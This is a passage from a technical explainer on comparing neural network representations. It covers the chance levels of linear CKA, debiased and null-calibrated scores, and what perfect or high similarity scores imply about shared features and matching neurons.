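The trained models had an advantage of 0.0545 on the scale of representational similarity analysis. Switching to a different set of the same number of vowels changed this advantage by 0.146 on average, while going from five vowels to 28 changed it by only 0.005. In these comparisons, each row of the matrix is the average over many recordings of one vowel, which adds a choice that does not arise when each row is a single image. But every comparison requires choosing which inputs to include, and in one language, changing which stretches of audio counted as vowels shrank a gap of −0.047 to −0.002. In the three-signal example, a different probe set could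 put more variance on the signals that the networks do not share, which would lower the CKA below 0.94.

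## Ruling out a high score produced by chance

A similarity score is evidence that two networks are related only if it is higher than the score that unrelated networks would get on the same probe set. For linear CKA, this chance level is above 0, and it can be close to 1 when the layers have many neurons and the probe set is small. A CKA of 0.6 can therefore be strong evidence or no evidence, depending on the chance level.

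### The chance level of linear CKA

Suppose two layers have d neurons each, and every activation in both is an independent random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The layers share nothing. Their expected CKA on n inputs follows from the entries of the two Gram matrices:

1. The inner product of an input with itself is a sum of d squares. Its average is d, and the average of its square is d² + 2d.
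2. The inner product of two different inputs is a sum of d terms that are as often negative as positive. Its average is 0, and the average of its square is d.
3. In the numerator of CKA, the n diagonal products average d² each, and the off-diagonal products cancel out. The numerator is therefore about nd².
4. The squared norm of each Gram matrix is about n(d² + 2d) + n(n − 1)d, which equals nd(n + d + 1). The denominator is the product of the two norms, so it has the same value.

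Dividing the numerator by the denominator gives

chance CKA ≈ d / (n + d + 1)

Centring the columns removes the 1, which makes no practical difference.

| Neurons per layer (d) | Inputs (n) | Chance level of linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 10,000 | 0.05 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.50 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 0.89 |

The chance level comes entirely from the diagonal of the Gram matrices, where each input is compared with itself. With 1,024 neurons, an input's inner product with itself is about 1,024, while its inner product with another input is typically about 32 in magnitude. Both matrices therefore have a strong diagonal and weak, random values elsewhere, which makes their cosine similarity high. They are alike only in that each input resembles itself more than it resembles the others, which is true of any two networks.

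For layers of different widths, the chance level is the geometric mean of the two layers' separate values. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an equivalent formula, taken from earlier work on the RV coefficient.

Neurons in real networks are correlated, which lowers the chance level. The participation ratio measures how many directions carry a layer's variance. It is the square of the sum of the principal components' variances, divided by the sum of the squares of those variances. It equals d if all directions carry the same variance and 1 if a single direction carries all of it. For correlated Gaussian neurons, the calculation above gives the same formula with the participation ratio in place of d. So for Gaussian activations, d/(n + d + 1) is an upper limit on the chance level, and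 a layer's width alone does not determine that level.

Related networks also get inflated scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves this for two layers that share only part of their signal, so their true CKA (the value with unlimited inputs) is below 1. With a fixed number of inputs, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider, however weak the relationship. For example, if the true CKA is 0.25 and each layer has 1,024 independent neurons, the CKA measured on 1,024 inputs is about 0.63. A wide model can therefore appear more similar to a reference network than a narrow one does, even if both are equally related to it.

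### More inputs, or a corrected estimator

The simplest remedy is a larger probe set. Bringing the chance level down to 0.05 takes about 19 inputs per neuron, or roughly 78,000 inputs for a layer with 4,096 neurons. This is usually feasible for artificial networks but often impossible for brain recordings, where each input takes time in a scanner.

Another remedy is to leave out the diagonal. The debiased version of CKA does this in three steps:

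1. Set the diagonal of each Gram matrix to 0.
2. From every off-diagonal entry, subtract the sum of its row and the sum of its column, each divided by n − 2. Then add the sum of all entries divided by (n − 1)(n − 2).
3. Take the cosine similarity of the two resulting matrices.

Debiasing lowers CKA from 0.94 to 0.88 in the three-signal example. Debiased CKA ranges from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. Unrelated activations score about 0 on average, so small negative values are normal and mean only that there is no detectable relationship.

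Murphy and colleagues tested the correction by comparing a random matrix with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 neurons to random matrices with 10 to 250,000 neurons. According to the formula for unequal widths, the chance level of ordinary CKA rises from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range. Debiased CKA stayed at about 0 throughout.

They then compared two image classifiers with brain recordings from people who had viewed the same pictures. Shuffling the recordings so that each was paired with the wrong picture barely lowered ordinary CKA for functional MRI (fMRI) and did not lower it for magnetoencephalography (MEG). Debiased CKA was about 0 for shuffled recordings. With the correct pairing, it was slightly positive for fMRI and still about 0 for MEG. Without the shuffled control, ordinary CKA would have made the classifiers appear to match both kinds of recording.

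Murphy and colleagues found that shuffled brain recordings scored differently on ordinary CKA than random numbers of the same size, and they suggest that ordinary CKA partly detects a general pattern typical of brain data. A simpler explanation is that recorded responses correlate across the brain, so they have fewer effective dimensions (a lower participation ratio) than random numbers and therefore a different chance level.

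Debiased CKA corrects for having few inputs but not for recording few neurons. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) showed in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that debiased CKA underestimates similarity when the recorded neurons are a sample from a larger population. If γ is the participation ratio of each population and Q is the number of neurons recorded from each, debiased CKA is approximately the true value divided by 1 + (γ − 1)/Q. With γ = 300 and Q = 200, two populations with identical geometry would score about 0.40.

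Their own estimator also leaves out the terms in which a neuron is multiplied by itself. They tested it by splitting the electrodes in one region of a monkey's brain into two separate sets, which should have a CKA of 1 on average. Their estimate was close to 1 even with few electrodes, while ordinary and debiased CKA were well below 1. The estimator still has some bias, because CKA is a ratio and correcting its parts does not fully correct the ratio.

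This correction accounts for neurons missing from a sample, so someone who has recorded every neuron in a layer doesn't need it. Using the estimator anyway can mislead. In synthetic tests in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, where the layers shared a real signal, the estimator stayed near its maximum at every width, far above debiased CKA.

### Null calibration

Debiasing requires a separate derivation for each score. Null calibration works with any score, because it measures the chance level on the data themselves. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* sets out the procedure as follows:

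1. Compute the score s for the two activation matrices as usual.
2. Shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that each input in one network is paired with a random input in the other, and compute the score again. Repeat this K times, for example 200.
3. Put the K shuffled scores and the observed score in one list and sort it from lowest to highest. The threshold τ is the value at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, where α is the accepted rate of false positives. For K = 200 and α = 0.05, it is the 191st of 201 values.
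4. Compute the p-value, which is 1 plus the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the observed one, divided by K + 1.
5. Compute the calibrated score, which is 0 if s is below τ and otherwise

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (s_max − τ)

where s_max is the highest possible value of the score, which is 1 for CKA.

Shuffling changes only how inputs are paired between the two networks. It preserves each layer's width, each neuron's variance and the correlations between neurons, so the shuffled scores include any inflation these properties cause.

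Suppose two layers have a CKA of 0.60 and the threshold is 0.52. The calibrated score is (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.17. If none of 200 shuffled scores reached 0.60, the p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. The relationship is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is much weaker than it appears from the raw score. With a threshold of 0.06, the same CKA would give a calibrated score of about 0.57.

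Studies need to report both the p-value and the calibrated score because, with many inputs, a tiny excess over chance can have a very small p-value. The calibrated score shows the size of the excess, but it depends on the chosen α, and there is no independent standard for interpreting a value such as 0.17.

The synthetic tests in the same paper covered 128 to 4,096 inputs, 128 to 2,048 neurons, and both normal and heavy-tailed distributions. When the two matrices were independent, raw scores rose with the ratio of neurons to inputs, while calibrated scores stayed at 0. The false positive rate was at or below the intended 5%. To measure power, the researchers added a shared signal of varying strength to both matrices, and the detection rate rose quickly as the signal got stronger. When they increased the noise until it overwhelmed the signal, raw scores remained at about 0.4 to 0.6, while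 calibrated scores fell to nearly 0.

Ranking the observed score among the shuffled ones mathematically guarantees the false-positive result. The power result is more informative, though it comes from planted signals that are simpler than the relationships between real networks. Real networks provide some evidence that the correction tracks width. For pairs of pretrained image models compared on the same 1,024 images, the threshold rose with the combined width of the two layers (correlation 0.88).

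In the synthetic tests, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA, so either is suitable for comparing one pair of layers. Calibration is more useful for scores that have no debiased version, such as Procrustes similarity, whose chance level also rises with width. Calibrating CKA is fast because the Gram matrices need computing only once and each shuffle just reorders one of them. With 200 shuffles, this took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an older graphics card. Procrustes and CCA, however, need a new matrix decomposition for every shuffle.

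With K shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1), so the project page for *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* recommends 1,000 to 10,000 shuffles for main results and accepts 200 for screening. If the threshold reaches 1, the score carries no information at that ratio of neurons to inputs. One can then add inputs, reduce the number of dimensions with principal components, or use a different score.

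### Searching for the best pair of layers

Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Networks with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs. The highest of 768 chance scores is above the average chance score, so this search inflates the reported score a second time, and the inflation grows with the depth of the networks.

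*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows that the expected maximum chance score across M pairs of layers is at most the average chance score plus a constant times σ√(log M), where σ measures how much chance scores vary. The limit holds even if the scores of neighbouring layers are correlated, as they usually are.

An illustration on the project page applies this limit to unrelated layers and 128 inputs and gets a CKA of 0.825, attributing 0.669 to width and 0.156 to the search. The 0.156 is too high for random data of this kind. Chance scores for independent Gaussian layers of that size (about 256 neurons) vary by only about 0.004, so the best of a thousand would be roughly 0.01 above the average. In real networks, differences between layers in width or participation ratio are probably a greater problem, because the search then favours the pairs with the highest chance level,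 whether or not they are the most closely related.

Correcting for the search over pairs of layers requires calibrating the maximum score, since that is the number reported. Each shuffle reorders the inputs in the same way for every layer of the second network, which preserves the correlations between layers. One then recomputes the scores for all pairs of layers and records the highest. These maxima give the threshold, p-value and calibrated score in the usual way. The method also works for other summaries, such as the average of the five best pairs.

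In tests on pairs of synthetic networks with 2 to 128 independent random layers and eight times as many neurons as inputs, the raw maximum rose with the number of layers, but the calibrated maximum did not. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum still inflated the scores, because the search came after the correction.

Comparing many pairs of networks also makes false positives more likely. At α = 0.05, a study of 204 unrelated pairs would produce about ten false positives, so the p-values need a correction for multiple comparisons, such as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

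### Scores whose chance level does not depend on width

The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score is the average fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours in one network that are also among its k nearest neighbours in the other. If the networks are unrelated, an input's neighbours in one network are k random picks from the remaining n − 1 inputs, so the chance level of the score is k/(n − 1). With k = 10, it is 0.01 for 1,024 inputs and 0.08 for 128 inputs. Linear CKA with 1,024 neurons has chance levels of 0.50 and 0.89 for the same numbers of inputs.

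Width does not appear in the formula because the score uses only the ranking of distances and a fixed number of neighbours. Calibration therefore changes the score very little, whereas it can change CKA a lot. This difference is central to a later dispute about whether vision and language models converge. Neighbour scores and CKA are also on different scales. With 1,024 inputs, a neighbour score of 0.15 is 15 times its chance level, though it may look low next to a CKA of 0.60.

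Representational similarity analysis also has a chance level of about 0 at any width, because it correlates distances between different inputs and ignores the diagonal. Chance levels in the CCA family are less predictable. In the synthetic tests, the chance level of mean CCA peaked when there were about as many neurons as inputs, and PWCCA's approached 1 beyond that point. Width had little effect on SVCCA, but only because that implementation kept a small, fixed number of components. With the usual 99% variance threshold, the number of components can grow with the layer, so SVCCA is no longer protected from the effect of width.

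### What passing the check means

The shuffling test assumes that the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that if the networks were unrelated, any pairing of rows would be as likely as any other. This assumption fails when inputs come in groups, such as frames from the same video or words from the same sentence. Suppose a probe set has 100 frames from each of ten videos. Each network will probably give similar activations to frames from the same video, and shuffling all 1,000 frames destroys this grouping. The shuffled scores are then too low, so the observed score looks more significant than it is.

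The solution is to restrict the shuffling. Reordering whole videos tests whether the networks agree on which videos are similar, and reordering frames within each video tests whether they agree on how those frames differ. With only ten videos, the first test has far less data than the number of frames suggests.

Even when the assumption holds, passing the test shows only that the two sets of activations are related. Suppose network A has one neuron, which detects outdoor photos, and network B has one neuron, which detects animals. If animals appear more often in outdoor photos, the two neurons might have a correlation of 0.3. CKA between single neurons is the squared correlation, here 0.09. With 10,000 photos the threshold is about 0.0004, so the networks easily pass the test even though they have no feature in common. The relationship comes entirely from the photos.

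Passing does not show that the networks learned anything, either. A random linear map to a large number of neurons approximately preserves the distances between its inputs, so two untrained networks can have closely related activations. In one of the synthetic tests, the researchers fed the same random inputs to unrelated random networks, and calibrated CKA stayed at 0. That result may not hold for photographs, which resemble one another much more than random inputs do. Comparing the trained networks' calibrated score with the score of untrained copies would show how much of the similarity depends on training.

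Two networks can still get a high calibrated score when some of their features differ, because calibration does not change how much weight the score gives each direction of activation space. If the four images in the three-signal example represented four equally common types among 10,000 photos, the chance level would be close to 0 and the calibrated CKA would still be 0.94, although one network represents colour and the other texture.

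## What a perfect score proves, and what rotation hides

Calibration shows whether a score is above chance. It is easiest to work out how much a score implies about features when the score is perfect, because a linear CKA of 1 and a Procrustes distance of 0 both occur exactly when one activation matrix is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other on the probe set.

### Why a perfect score means a rotated copy

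Let X and Y be the activation matrices of networks A and B. If one layer is narrower, add columns of zeros to its matrix until the widths are equal. The following three statements are then equivalent:

- The linear CKA of X and Y is 1.
- Their Procrustes distance is 0.
- Y = cXQ for some rotation Q and some positive number c.

The proof has three parts.

1. A rotated copy gets perfect scores. If Y = cXQ, then YYᵀ = c²XXᵀ, and the cosine similarity between a matrix and a positive multiple of it is 1. The Procrustes distance is 0 because normalisation removes c and the best rotation removes Q.
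2. A Procrustes distance of 0 implies a rotated copy, because some rotation then turns one normalised matrix exactly into the other.
3. A CKA of 1 also implies a rotated copy. A cosine similarity reaches 1 only when one Gram matrix is a positive multiple of the other, so after rescaling X the two Gram matrices are equal. Now send each row of X to the same row of Y, and each weighted sum of rows of X to the same weighted sum of rows of Y. For a list of weights a, the squared length of the sum is aᵀXXᵀa in A and aᵀYYᵀa in B, and these are equal. The map therefore preserves all lengths. (It is also consistent: if two weighted sums coincide in A, their difference has length 0, so the matching sums coincide in B.) A linear map that preserves lengths on part of a space extends to a rotation of the whole space.

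The argument requires linear CKA. *Contravariance Theory* notes that a CKA of 1 with a nonlinear kernel does not guarantee a linear map between the two sets of activations. A mean CCA of 1 proves less than a linear CKA of 1. When the layers have equal widths and there are many more inputs than neurons, it shows only that some invertible linear map connects them.

### Which senses of sharing features follow

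Suppose Y = XQ. A linear readout of A is a weighted sum of its neurons, Xw. Network B with the weights Qᵀw gives the same value on every input, since YQᵀw = XQQᵀw = Xw. Every direction that represents a feature in A therefore has a counterpart in B, so the networks share features in sense (b).

A perfect score also implies shared decodable information, sense (d). The weights w and Qᵀw have the same length, so a penalty on large weights doesn't favour either network's readout. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) makes this connection explicit. Rotating or shifting the activations doesn't change the accuracy of a linear decoder that has an intercept and a penalty on its squared weights. If the networks differ in scale, the penalty must be rescaled to match.

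A perfect score also implies a shared dictionary, sense (c), in a limited form. If A's activations can be approximated by sparse combinations of a dictionary's elements, rotating those elements gives a dictionary that fits B's activations with the same coefficients and the same error, and the same holds from B to A. Two sparse autoencoders trained separately may still find different dictionaries.

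Shared use, sense (e), remains open, because the score does not include the weights of the later layers.

All of this holds only for the inputs in the probe set. *Contravariance Theory* likewise limits what a CKA score from a finite sample shows to the sampled inputs, unless those inputs determine the networks' behaviour on the whole task. Two classifiers could be rotated copies of each other on photographs and unrelated on drawings. The match may also fail on new photographs. If the probe set has 100 images and the layer has 512 neurons, the centred activations span at most 99 dimensions, so the score doesn't measure similarity in the other 413 or more, which other images may use.

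A researcher can test for such a gap by fitting the rotation on some inputs and measuring the error on others, as Li and Ni did. If the rotation reproduces the activations on all 300 new inputs drawn at random, then with 95% confidence it fails on less than about 1% of such inputs. This bound applies only to inputs like those sampled.

### A perfect score with no matching neurons

Two networks can get a perfect score without sharing neurons (sense (a)), and the mismatch can be extreme. Suppose network A has a layer of 64 neurons, each carrying a different one of 64 uncorrelated features with variance 1. Network B carries the same features, rotated by a Hadamard matrix, which is a square matrix of 1s and −1s whose rows are perpendicular.

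This matrix starts as the 2×2 matrix whose rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Arranging four copies of it in a square and flipping the signs of the bottom-right copy gives a 4×4 matrix. Repeating this step four more times gives a 64×64 matrix. Its rows are orthogonal and each has length 8, so dividing every entry by 8 produces a rotation.

Each neuron in B is now a sum of all 64 features, with weights of 1/8 or −1/8. CKA is 1, the Procrustes distance is 0, and a linear readout recovers each feature from B exactly. But every neuron in A has a correlation of 0.125 or −0.125 with every neuron in B, so a neuron in A explains 1/64 of the variance of any neuron in B.

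No rotation of this layer could produce a worse mismatch. For each neuron in A, the squared correlations with B's 64 neurons add up to 1, so the largest correlation is at least 0.125 (the square root of 1/64) in magnitude. This minimum is lower in wider layers, and with 1,024 neurons a Hadamard rotation brings every correlation down to about 0.03. If B had the same neurons as A in another order, the best correlations would all be 1, and so would CKA. A perfect score in this layer is therefore compatible with best matches anywhere from 0.125 to 1.

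The difference matters to anyone who works with individual neurons. Suppose a researcher finds that neuron 5 of A detects dogs and removes it. The layer loses the dog feature, and the other 63 features don't change. If the researcher relies on the CKA of 1 and removes neuron 5 from B, expecting the same result, every feature, including dogs, remains almost perfectly readable, with a readout error of 1/64 of its variance.

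Whether trained networks differ from each other by rotations like this one is an empirical question, which neuron matching can answer and CKA cannot.

### How much a score below 1 guarantees

Real comparisons almost never give a score of exactly 1, and a score of 0.996 appears as 1.00 when rounded to two decimals. What a score this close to 1 guarantees depends on how many directions the layer uses and how strong they are.

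One guarantee concerns a single feature. Suppose that a feature is one of A's principal components and is missing from B, so that no neuron in B correlates with it. The highest score that B can then reach is the one it gets by copying everything else in A exactly:

highest Procrustes similarity = √(1 − p)

highest linear CKA = √(1 − q)

Here p is the feature's share of A's total variance, and q is its squared variance divided by the sum of the squared variances of all of A's principal components. Only a score above these limits rules out the feature's complete absence.

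| Principal components of A's layer | Highest Procrustes similarity with one feature missing | Highest CKA with one feature missing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of equal variance | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| 64 of equal variance | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| 768 of equal variance | 0.9993 | 0.9993 |
| One with 50% of the variance, 50 with 1% each (one of the 50 missing) | 0.995 | 0.9998 |

If a layer has 64 equally strong features, the score can be 0.95 with six of them missing from the other network, and 0.90 with twelve missing. In the three-signal example, colour has 20% of A's variance, so if B lacks colour, Procrustes similarity can be at most 0.89 and CKA at most 0.97. The actual scores were 0.80 and 0.94, so neither ruled out that colour was missing from B, and it was missing.

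Harvey and colleagues describe a different guarantee, about readouts on average. They start with a decoding target, a list with one number per input, such as 1 for images with a dog and −1 for the rest. They find each network's best linear readout of the target, subject to a penalty on large weights, and measure the two readouts' agreement by the inner product of their outputs. They then average this agreement over random targets whose values have equal variance and are uncorrelated between inputs. After normalisation, the average equals linear CKA. If the penalty applies to the size of the output instead of the weights, the average is the mean squared CCA.

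So CKA measures agreement between linear readouts, which is a better basis for discussing features than distances alone. But it averages this agreement over random targets, and a high average does not guarantee agreement on one particular property. Labels assigned to images by independent coin flips satisfy the condition on the targets, while properties such as "contains a dog" are far more regular.

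For that reason, Harvey and colleagues also derive the best-case and worst-case agreement over all targets of unit length. These are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the average of K₁K₂ and K₂K₁, where K₁ and K₂ are the two networks' Gram matrices. In the three-signal example, agreement is highest for the shared signal s1 and 0 for colour, even though CKA is 0.94. The worst case is also 0 for two identical networks if there is some target that neither can decode, which happens whenever the probe set has more inputs than the layer has neurons. It is therefore informative only when the targets are limited to those that at least one network can decode.

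For the Procrustes distance, Harvey and colleagues prove limits in both directions. Rescale each activation matrix to a total variance of 1, let s be the squared Procrustes distance, and let E be the average squared difference between the two networks' readouts. Then

s²/R ≤ E ≤ (4s − s²)/R

where R is the participation ratio of the difference between the two Gram matrices, computed with the absolute values of its eigenvalues. It measures in how many directions the Gram matrices differ, and it is at least 2. In the three-signal example s is 0.40 and R is 2, so E must lie between 0.08 and 0.72. Its actual value is 0.08.

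A small Procrustes distance therefore forces the readouts to be similar on average. The reverse holds only if R is small. Suppose E is 0.01. With R = 2, s can be at most 0.14, so the Procrustes similarity is at least 0.93. With R = 100, s can be as high as 1, so the similarity can be as low as 0.50. Small differences in many directions barely affect the average readout, but they add up to a large Procrustes distance.

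*Contravariance Theory* connects the two scores by proving that a high enough CKA forces a good Procrustes fit. Suppose that A's layer is no wider than B's, and apply the best rotation to A's activations along with a suitable rescaling. Dividing the theorem's squared error by B's total variance gives the share of B's variance that A fails to reproduce:

unexplained share ≤ √(2r(1 − CKA)/γ)

In this formula, γ is the participation ratio of B's activations, and r is the rank of the difference between the two rescaled Gram matrices. This rank is at most the total number of neurons in the two layers. The three-signal example meets the formula's limit exactly, with r = 2, γ = 1.47 and an unexplained share of 0.40.

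The table applies the formula to two layers of 64 neurons each, with r at its maximum of 128.

| Linear CKA | Unexplained share at most, if B uses all 64 directions equally (γ = 64) | Unexplained share at most, if B's variance is concentrated (γ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.45 | No guarantee |
| 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 0.999 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 0.9999 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

These are worst cases, and most pairs of layers will do better. If the rank stays fixed and the smallest non-zero variances do not approach 0, the unexplained share shrinks in proportion to 1 − CKA rather than to its square root. Still, a CKA of 0.95, high by the standards of many papers, guarantees little for a 64-neuron layer and nothing if the variance is concentrated in a few directions. Even an unexplained share of 0.02 could be one whole feature that carries 2% of the variance.

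The bound also applies to any flexible linear fit, because rotations are among the linear maps such a fit allows. But a perfect linear fit between two layers does not guarantee high CKA.

### When the nonlinearity forces neurons to match

Two networks could still be rotated copies of each other with no matching neurons. *Contravariance Theory* gives the best argument that this should be rare in networks trained on difficult tasks. It distinguishes weak alignment, where a linear map (plus a constant) turns one layer's activations into the other's, from strong alignment, where each neuron in one network is a multiple of a single neuron in the other. Its main theorem is that weak alignment at two adjacent layers implies strong alignment at the earlier one, provided the network really uses the nonlinearity between them.

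The argument concerns activations before the ReLU and relies on the ReLU's kink at 0, where its slope changes from 0 to 1.

1. Let z be A's activations at some layer. Weak alignment gives a linear map E that turns z into B's activations at that layer, and a linear map E′ that does the same at the next layer.
2. There are now two ways to get from z to B's next layer. One applies A's ReLU and weights, followed by E′. The other applies E, followed by B's ReLU and weights. Both must give the same result.
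3. Along the first route, the result changes slope wherever one of A's neurons crosses 0, if the next layer reads that neuron. E′ is linear and loses no information, so it can neither remove a kink nor add one.
4. Along the second route, the result changes slope wherever one of B's neurons crosses 0.
5. The kinks must therefore be in the same places. The points where a neuron of A equals 0 form a flat surface, and some neuron of B must equal 0 on the same surface. Two linear functions that are 0 on the same surface are multiples of each other, so this neuron of B is a multiple of the neuron of A.

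The first section's example, in which B's neurons are A's edge and colour neurons rotated by 45 degrees, shows how this happens. A's next layer has kinks along the lines where edge or colour is 0, while B's has them along the two diagonals. Where edge passes through 0 while colour is 1, the slope of A's next layer changes. Both of B's neurons are about 0.71 there, well away from 0, so B's next layer has no kink. No linear map between the next layers can remove this difference, so they are not weakly aligned.

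The theorem also covers the softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, with curvature in place of kinks. In transformers, it extends to the neurons inside the feed-forward blocks and, in a modified form, to attention heads. It does not extend to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis and is where researchers often compute CKA for language models.

Agreement at two adjacent layers also gives evidence about how the networks use their representations, which agreement at a single layer does not. Suppose that mapping one network's activations to the other's and then applying the next layer gives the same result as applying the next layer first and then mapping. The step between those layers is then the same computation in both networks, up to linear maps. Later layers may still use the result differently.

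#### The conditions

The theorem counts a neuron as used if inputs push it to both sides of 0 and the next layer gives it a non-zero weight. No two counted neurons may have the same zero surface. A small example shows why inputs must reach both sides of 0. Suppose that A and B each have a spare layer that only passes on 64 non-negative features. A's spare layer copies them. B's mixes them with the Hadamard rotation and adds a constant large enough to keep every value positive, and its next layer undoes both steps. The two networks then agree linearly at both layers and produce the same outputs, but the correlations between their neurons in the spare layer are at most 0.125 if the features are uncorrelated. The ReLUs in the spare layers never switch off, so they have no kinks to match and the theorem doesn't count these neurons as used.

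The theorem guarantees more matched neurons for harder tasks. Let m be the smallest number of used neurons with which a network of this architecture can reach a given loss, and let d be the width of A's layer. If A reaches that loss, at least a fraction m/d of its neurons have a match in B. For a layer of 512 neurons, the guarantee is 75% if the task needs 384 neurons and about 10% if it needs 50.

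Nobody has measured m for a modern network. *Contravariance Theory* suggests that m/d is often moderate or high, because image classifiers have modest widths compared with the range of categories in ImageNet, and because larger language models keep improving with scale. This evidence is indirect, since the lower loss of a larger model does not show how many neurons are indispensable at a given layer. The paper calls for estimating the ratio through pruning experiments and retraining at restricted widths.

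Real networks are also never exactly aligned. A second theorem allows for small errors. It guarantees that the share of approximately matched neurons is at least m/d minus a penalty that grows with the alignment errors at both layers. The penalty includes a constant that depends on the family of networks being compared, and *Contravariance Theory* does not compute it for any real architecture. The theorem therefore shows that neurons must eventually match as the alignment errors shrink, but not how small the errors must be.

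One experiment suggests that trained networks are still some way from that limit. In AlexNet-like image classifiers trained from different seeds, a linear map predicts one network's activations from another's accurately before each ReLU but much less accurately after it. If the neurons matched one to one, up to positive scaling, the ReLU would preserve the match and the fit would stay good. *Contravariance Theory* interprets the gap as a sign that the networks use their nonlinearities. That may be right, but we would also expect a gap if many neurons had no counterpart in the other network.

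#### Why one layer's score is not enough

A high CKA at one layer does not satisfy these conditions. The kink argument needs two adjacent layers, and the theorem is about values before the nonlinearity, whereas researchers often compute CKA after it. CKA is also computed on a finite probe set, while kinks exist only in a continuous region of activations. The score does not show which neurons the next layer reads or how many the task requires.

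Computing CKA at both layers would help only if both scores were close enough to 1 for the Procrustes bound to be informative. Anyone who can record activations from both networks can compare their neurons directly, which is easier than checking the theorem's conditions.

### Whether equal outputs imply equal features

The kink argument assumes that two networks agree linearly and does not explain why they would. *Contravariance Theory* offers one explanation, which it calls zippering. If two networks agree linearly at a late layer and each layer is minimal (has no redundant units), then agreement spreads backwards one layer at a time, and the neurons match in every earlier layer the theorem covers. Exceptions make up a vanishingly small part of all possible weight settings, but whether training steers networks towards them is an open question.

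In the version that allows for errors, the error can grow by a constant factor at each step backwards, so the guarantee can weaken quickly with depth. The proofs are also long and new. Some of their key steps came from exchanges with ChatGPT-5.5-Pro, though the human authors say they verified all the final proofs. The kink argument for two layers is short enough to check by hand.

Identifiability theory, the study of which internal representations are compatible with the same outputs, gives a simpler result for the last layer. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models that compute a vector f(x) for the input x and a vector g(y) for each possible label y, and make the probability of y proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Image classifiers have this form, and so do language models such as GPT-2, where the labels are the possible next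 tokens (words or parts of words).

Suppose that two such models give the same probabilities for every input. For any pair of labels, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₂)), because the normalising constant cancels out. This weighted sum of the coordinates of f(x) must therefore be equal in the two models. If f(x) has M dimensions, and M pairs of labels have difference vectors g(y₁) − g(y₂) that are linearly independent in both models, then f(x) in one model is an invertible linear function of f(x) in the other.

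This requires at least M + 1 labels. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and roughly a thousand dimensions in its representation, so it easily meets this requirement. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 64 neurons in its last hidden layer does not, because its ten classes give only nine independent equations. This fits Kornblith and colleagues' finding that two such classifiers agreed on about ten of the 64 directions in that layer.

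Equal outputs thus imply shared directions in the last representation of a model with enough labels. The individual neurons can still differ, because the linear map between the representations can be any invertible one. CKA need not be high either, because the map can stretch some directions and shrink others. The theorem does not cover earlier layers.

It also requires exactly equal outputs, and near-equality is not enough. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that the outputs of two models can be arbitrarily close while no linear map connects their representations. Their construction rearranges the labels. Suppose that two classifiers with two-dimensional representations place four classes at equal distances around a circle:

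| Position on the circle | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Cat | Cat |
| Top | Dog | Car |
| Left | Car | Dog |
| Bottom | Truck | Truck |

Each image vector points exactly in the direction of its own class. If the label vectors have length 10 and the image vectors length 1, both classifiers give the correct class a probability of about 99.99%. Their outputs differ only in how they divide the remaining 0.01% among the wrong classes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their outputs, a standard measure of how much probability distributions differ, is about 0.0005, and it approaches 0 as the label vectors get longer.

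No linear map, even with a constant added, turns one arrangement into the other. Linear maps preserve midpoints, and the midpoint between cat and car is also the midpoint between dog and truck in A but not in B. With equally many images per class, the CKA between the two classifiers is 0.50.

Nielsen and colleagues conclude that if each input has a single label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss and still have dissimilar representations. In practice, some of their CIFAR-10 classifiers had similarly good accuracy but substantially different representations, apparently because of the same mechanism. High accuracy alone is therefore no reason to expect two networks to share directions.

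They also defined a stricter distance between output distributions, based on how log-probabilities vary across inputs and labels, so that differences among unlikely labels still count. If this distance is at most ε, then the dissimilarity of the representations, measured in a way that allows for linear maps, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. The bound is therefore looser for larger M. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had closer output distributions by this distance and more similar representations.

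## High scores between networks whose features differ

Two networks can have a linear CKA of 0.995 while sharing only one of their 51 features, if the shared feature varies much more than the others. High scores can also come from a few extreme inputs, from similarities among the raw inputs, or from a probe set that lacks the inputs that would show the difference. Researchers can usually detect these problems but only partly fix them.

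### One strong shared direction

Suppose that networks A and B each have a layer of 51 neurons, and that a researcher compares them on 10,000 photos. In both networks, neuron 1 carries the brightness of the photo, with a variance of 100. The other 50 neurons in each network carry signals with a variance of 1, which do not correlate with one another or with anything in the other network. The scores are

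CKA = 100² / (100² + 50) = 0.995

Procrustes similarity = 100 / (100 + 50) = 0.67

mean CCA = 1 / 51 = 0.02

Brightness makes up two-thirds of each layer's variance but 99.5% of the summed squared variances. The CKA is also far above chance. Each layer has a participation ratio of 2.2, so unrelated layers with the same variances would have a CKA of about 0.0002 on 10,000 photos. The example is also consistent with the Procrustes bound in *Contravariance Theory*. At this CKA, the bound allows the best rotation to leave up to two-thirds of B's variance unexplained, and in the example it leaves exactly two-thirds.

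Procrustes similarity gives a better warning than CKA here, but a stronger shared signal would raise it too:

| Variance of brightness | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity | Mean CCA |
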